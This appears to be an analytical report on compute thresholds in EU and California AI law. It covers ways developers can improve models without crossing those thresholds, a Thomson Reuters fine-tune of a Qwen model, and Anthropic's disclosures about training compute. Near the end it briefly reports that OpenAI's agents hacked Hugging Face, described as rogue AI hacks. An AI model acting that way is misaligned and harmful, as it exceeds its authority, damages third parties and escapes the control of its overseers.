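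Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to improve a model's abilities without a matching increase in the compute that the law counts. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines and SB 53, which have since narrowed some of the gaps they analyzed.

If a law doesn't specify whether later training stages count, a developer whose model is below the compute threshold could continue training it extensively on general data and call this fine-tuning. Counting all fine-tuning would close this loophole, but Pistillo and Villalobos thought it would be impractical because Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 percent of the original training compute.

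They derived this figure from the *Chinchilla* scaling experiments. The loss in those experiments varied by about 1 percent by chance, so an improvement of about 2 percent would be clear evidence of a better model. If loss falls as compute to the power of −0.15, the required increase in compute is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent, which they rounded up.

This rule is a reasonable way to detect disguised pretraining but a poor way to detect RL, because it measures improvement by loss, which barely reflects what RL adds. RL also took so little compute in the first reasoning models, about 1 percent of training compute on Ord's estimate, that it would not have counted under the rule. The rule also creates a small discontinuity. If a model had 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining, a further 1.3 × 10²⁵ would not count and the model would stay below 10²⁶, while 1.4 × 10²⁵ would count in full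 and put it over the threshold.

The second route is to reuse an existing model, through distillation or related methods. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold, so a student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could count as 2 × 10²⁵. But the savings in the examples they collected vary widely. In one set of experiments the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5, and another model needed 50 times less. The same student would count as 5 × 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ depending on which example the regulator followed.

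Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does, adds little to the total here. In the earlier example of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens from R1 took 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations. R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, so generating those tokens would take roughly another 3 × 10²⁰. The sum is less than 0.1 percent of the Qwen model's assumed pretraining compute. Training R1 took far more compute than either step, but Recital 111 does not mention the training of the model that generates the data.

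Model expansion, the third route, starts a larger network from the weights of a smaller trained one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of training compute. A developer who spent 5 × 10²⁴ operations might therefore have a model equivalent to one trained from scratch with between 6 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the EU's threshold.

Run-time compute is the hardest to fit into a training threshold. One paper estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more run-time compute can often replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, it estimates that 100,000 to a million times more can replace a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase. The paper recommends that lawmakers take this into account, but the user often chooses how long a model runs, months after training has ended. A regulator could instead require the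 developer to test the model with as much run-time compute as a determined user could afford.

### Seven months of progress for under $450,000

The compute added by further training can be small. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters put Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, through more mid-training and post-training. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in processor time, although the whole development programme cost about $40 million.

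The starting model was roughly comparable to the best models of November 2025. The finished model beat several models released between February and June 2026 on a wide range of tasks, which Chen and colleagues describe as up to seven months of progress. The average score rose from 73.0 percent for the starting model to 78.5 percent for the finished one, compared with 79.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

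The team never had more than 368 of NVIDIA's B200 processors. If it used all of them for the full three weeks, at about 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, the run took about 6 × 10²³ operations. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion weights for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount reported for the earlier Qwen3, pretraining took

6 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

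operations. These are rough estimates, but they leave a wide margin. Thomson Reuters would have added about 16 percent, half of what would make it a provider under the EU's indicative rule. The two stages together come to about 4.3 × 10²⁴, less than half of the EU's systemic-risk line and less than a twentieth of California's.

The gains were uneven, and the average gives a lot of weight to legal work. The score on a test of legal tasks for agents rose from 70.6 to 85.7 percent, while the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9 percent. Thomson therefore shows that a few weeks of well-chosen training can greatly improve a model's performance in one field, but it is no evidence that a small company can cheaply build a dangerous hacking model. A regulator counting operations could not tell if a developer had chosen a different field.

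### Claude models below the line

On December 4, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that this figure includes post-training and RL, so these models would stay below California's threshold even with every stage of their own training counted. The clarification, as reported, doesn't cover synthetic data generation, so the total under EU rules could be higher.

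Anthropic had given a similar answer before. Programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2025 note by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who reported that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10²⁶ model and said future models would be much bigger. The models became far more capable, but most of those released in 2026 still hadn't passed that threshold.

The largest Claude models may have crossed SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir_Nesov points out that a claim about "most" models allows for the Mythos and Fable models to be exceptions, and guesses that Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to Claude models below the threshold.

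Anthropic says that better methods now account for most of the improvement. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. The developer would still need compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A compute count for one finished model leaves out the failed runs and small trials through which the developer learned to train it so efficiently.

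The disclosure also affects proposals for international agreements to slow AI development. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would make improvements in training methods public. It assumes that governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that this assumption is close to failing. If each NVIDIA H100 processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 processors for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 3,200. The smaller cluster would be much easier to hide. Nesov is less alarmed because the most dangerous abilities may still need larger runs. Nesov estimates that if recent methods have made training three times as efficient, matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations.

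### Lowering the line

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

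A federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress in October 2026 uses the lower figure, 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In late November, Sacks added that the cutoff was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish's disclosure came four days later. For most of the year's Claude models, Anthropic used more compute than the proposed cutoff, but less than ten times as much.

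Sacks's worry about smaller companies becomes more justified over time. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million, which suggests about $10 million for 10²⁵. Few start-ups could have spent that on one run in 2024, but the price of an operation keeps falling. A revenue test like California's would protect small companies without exempting large companies' efficient models, but it would also exempt a small company that built something dangerous.

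Part of the disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models should rise as the leading companies use more compute, while one meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that once required 10²⁶ operations would require 10²⁵ after about two years and one month. A regulator who wanted to keep covering models with that ability would then have to lower the threshold tenfold, and more and more models would exceed it.

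Counting compute from every training stage is better than counting pretraining alone because it stops a developer from avoiding the law by moving compute into RL. A limit on pretraining loss would leave that option open. Even then, equal amounts of compute can have very different effects, as the first reasoning models showed. A law could give RL operations extra weight, but the right weight would differ between mathematics and virology and would change with each improvement in method.

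A lower compute threshold would not have settled every recent case. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold. But SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a hack that injured nobody might not have been reportable whatever the model's training compute. The Governor of California has since announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

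Article 51 itself gives the EU a partial remedy. The Commission can use evidence such as benchmark results to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and a provider whose model is above that threshold can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. But to designate a model below the threshold, the Commission first has to learn that it exists and obtain good evidence of what it can do.
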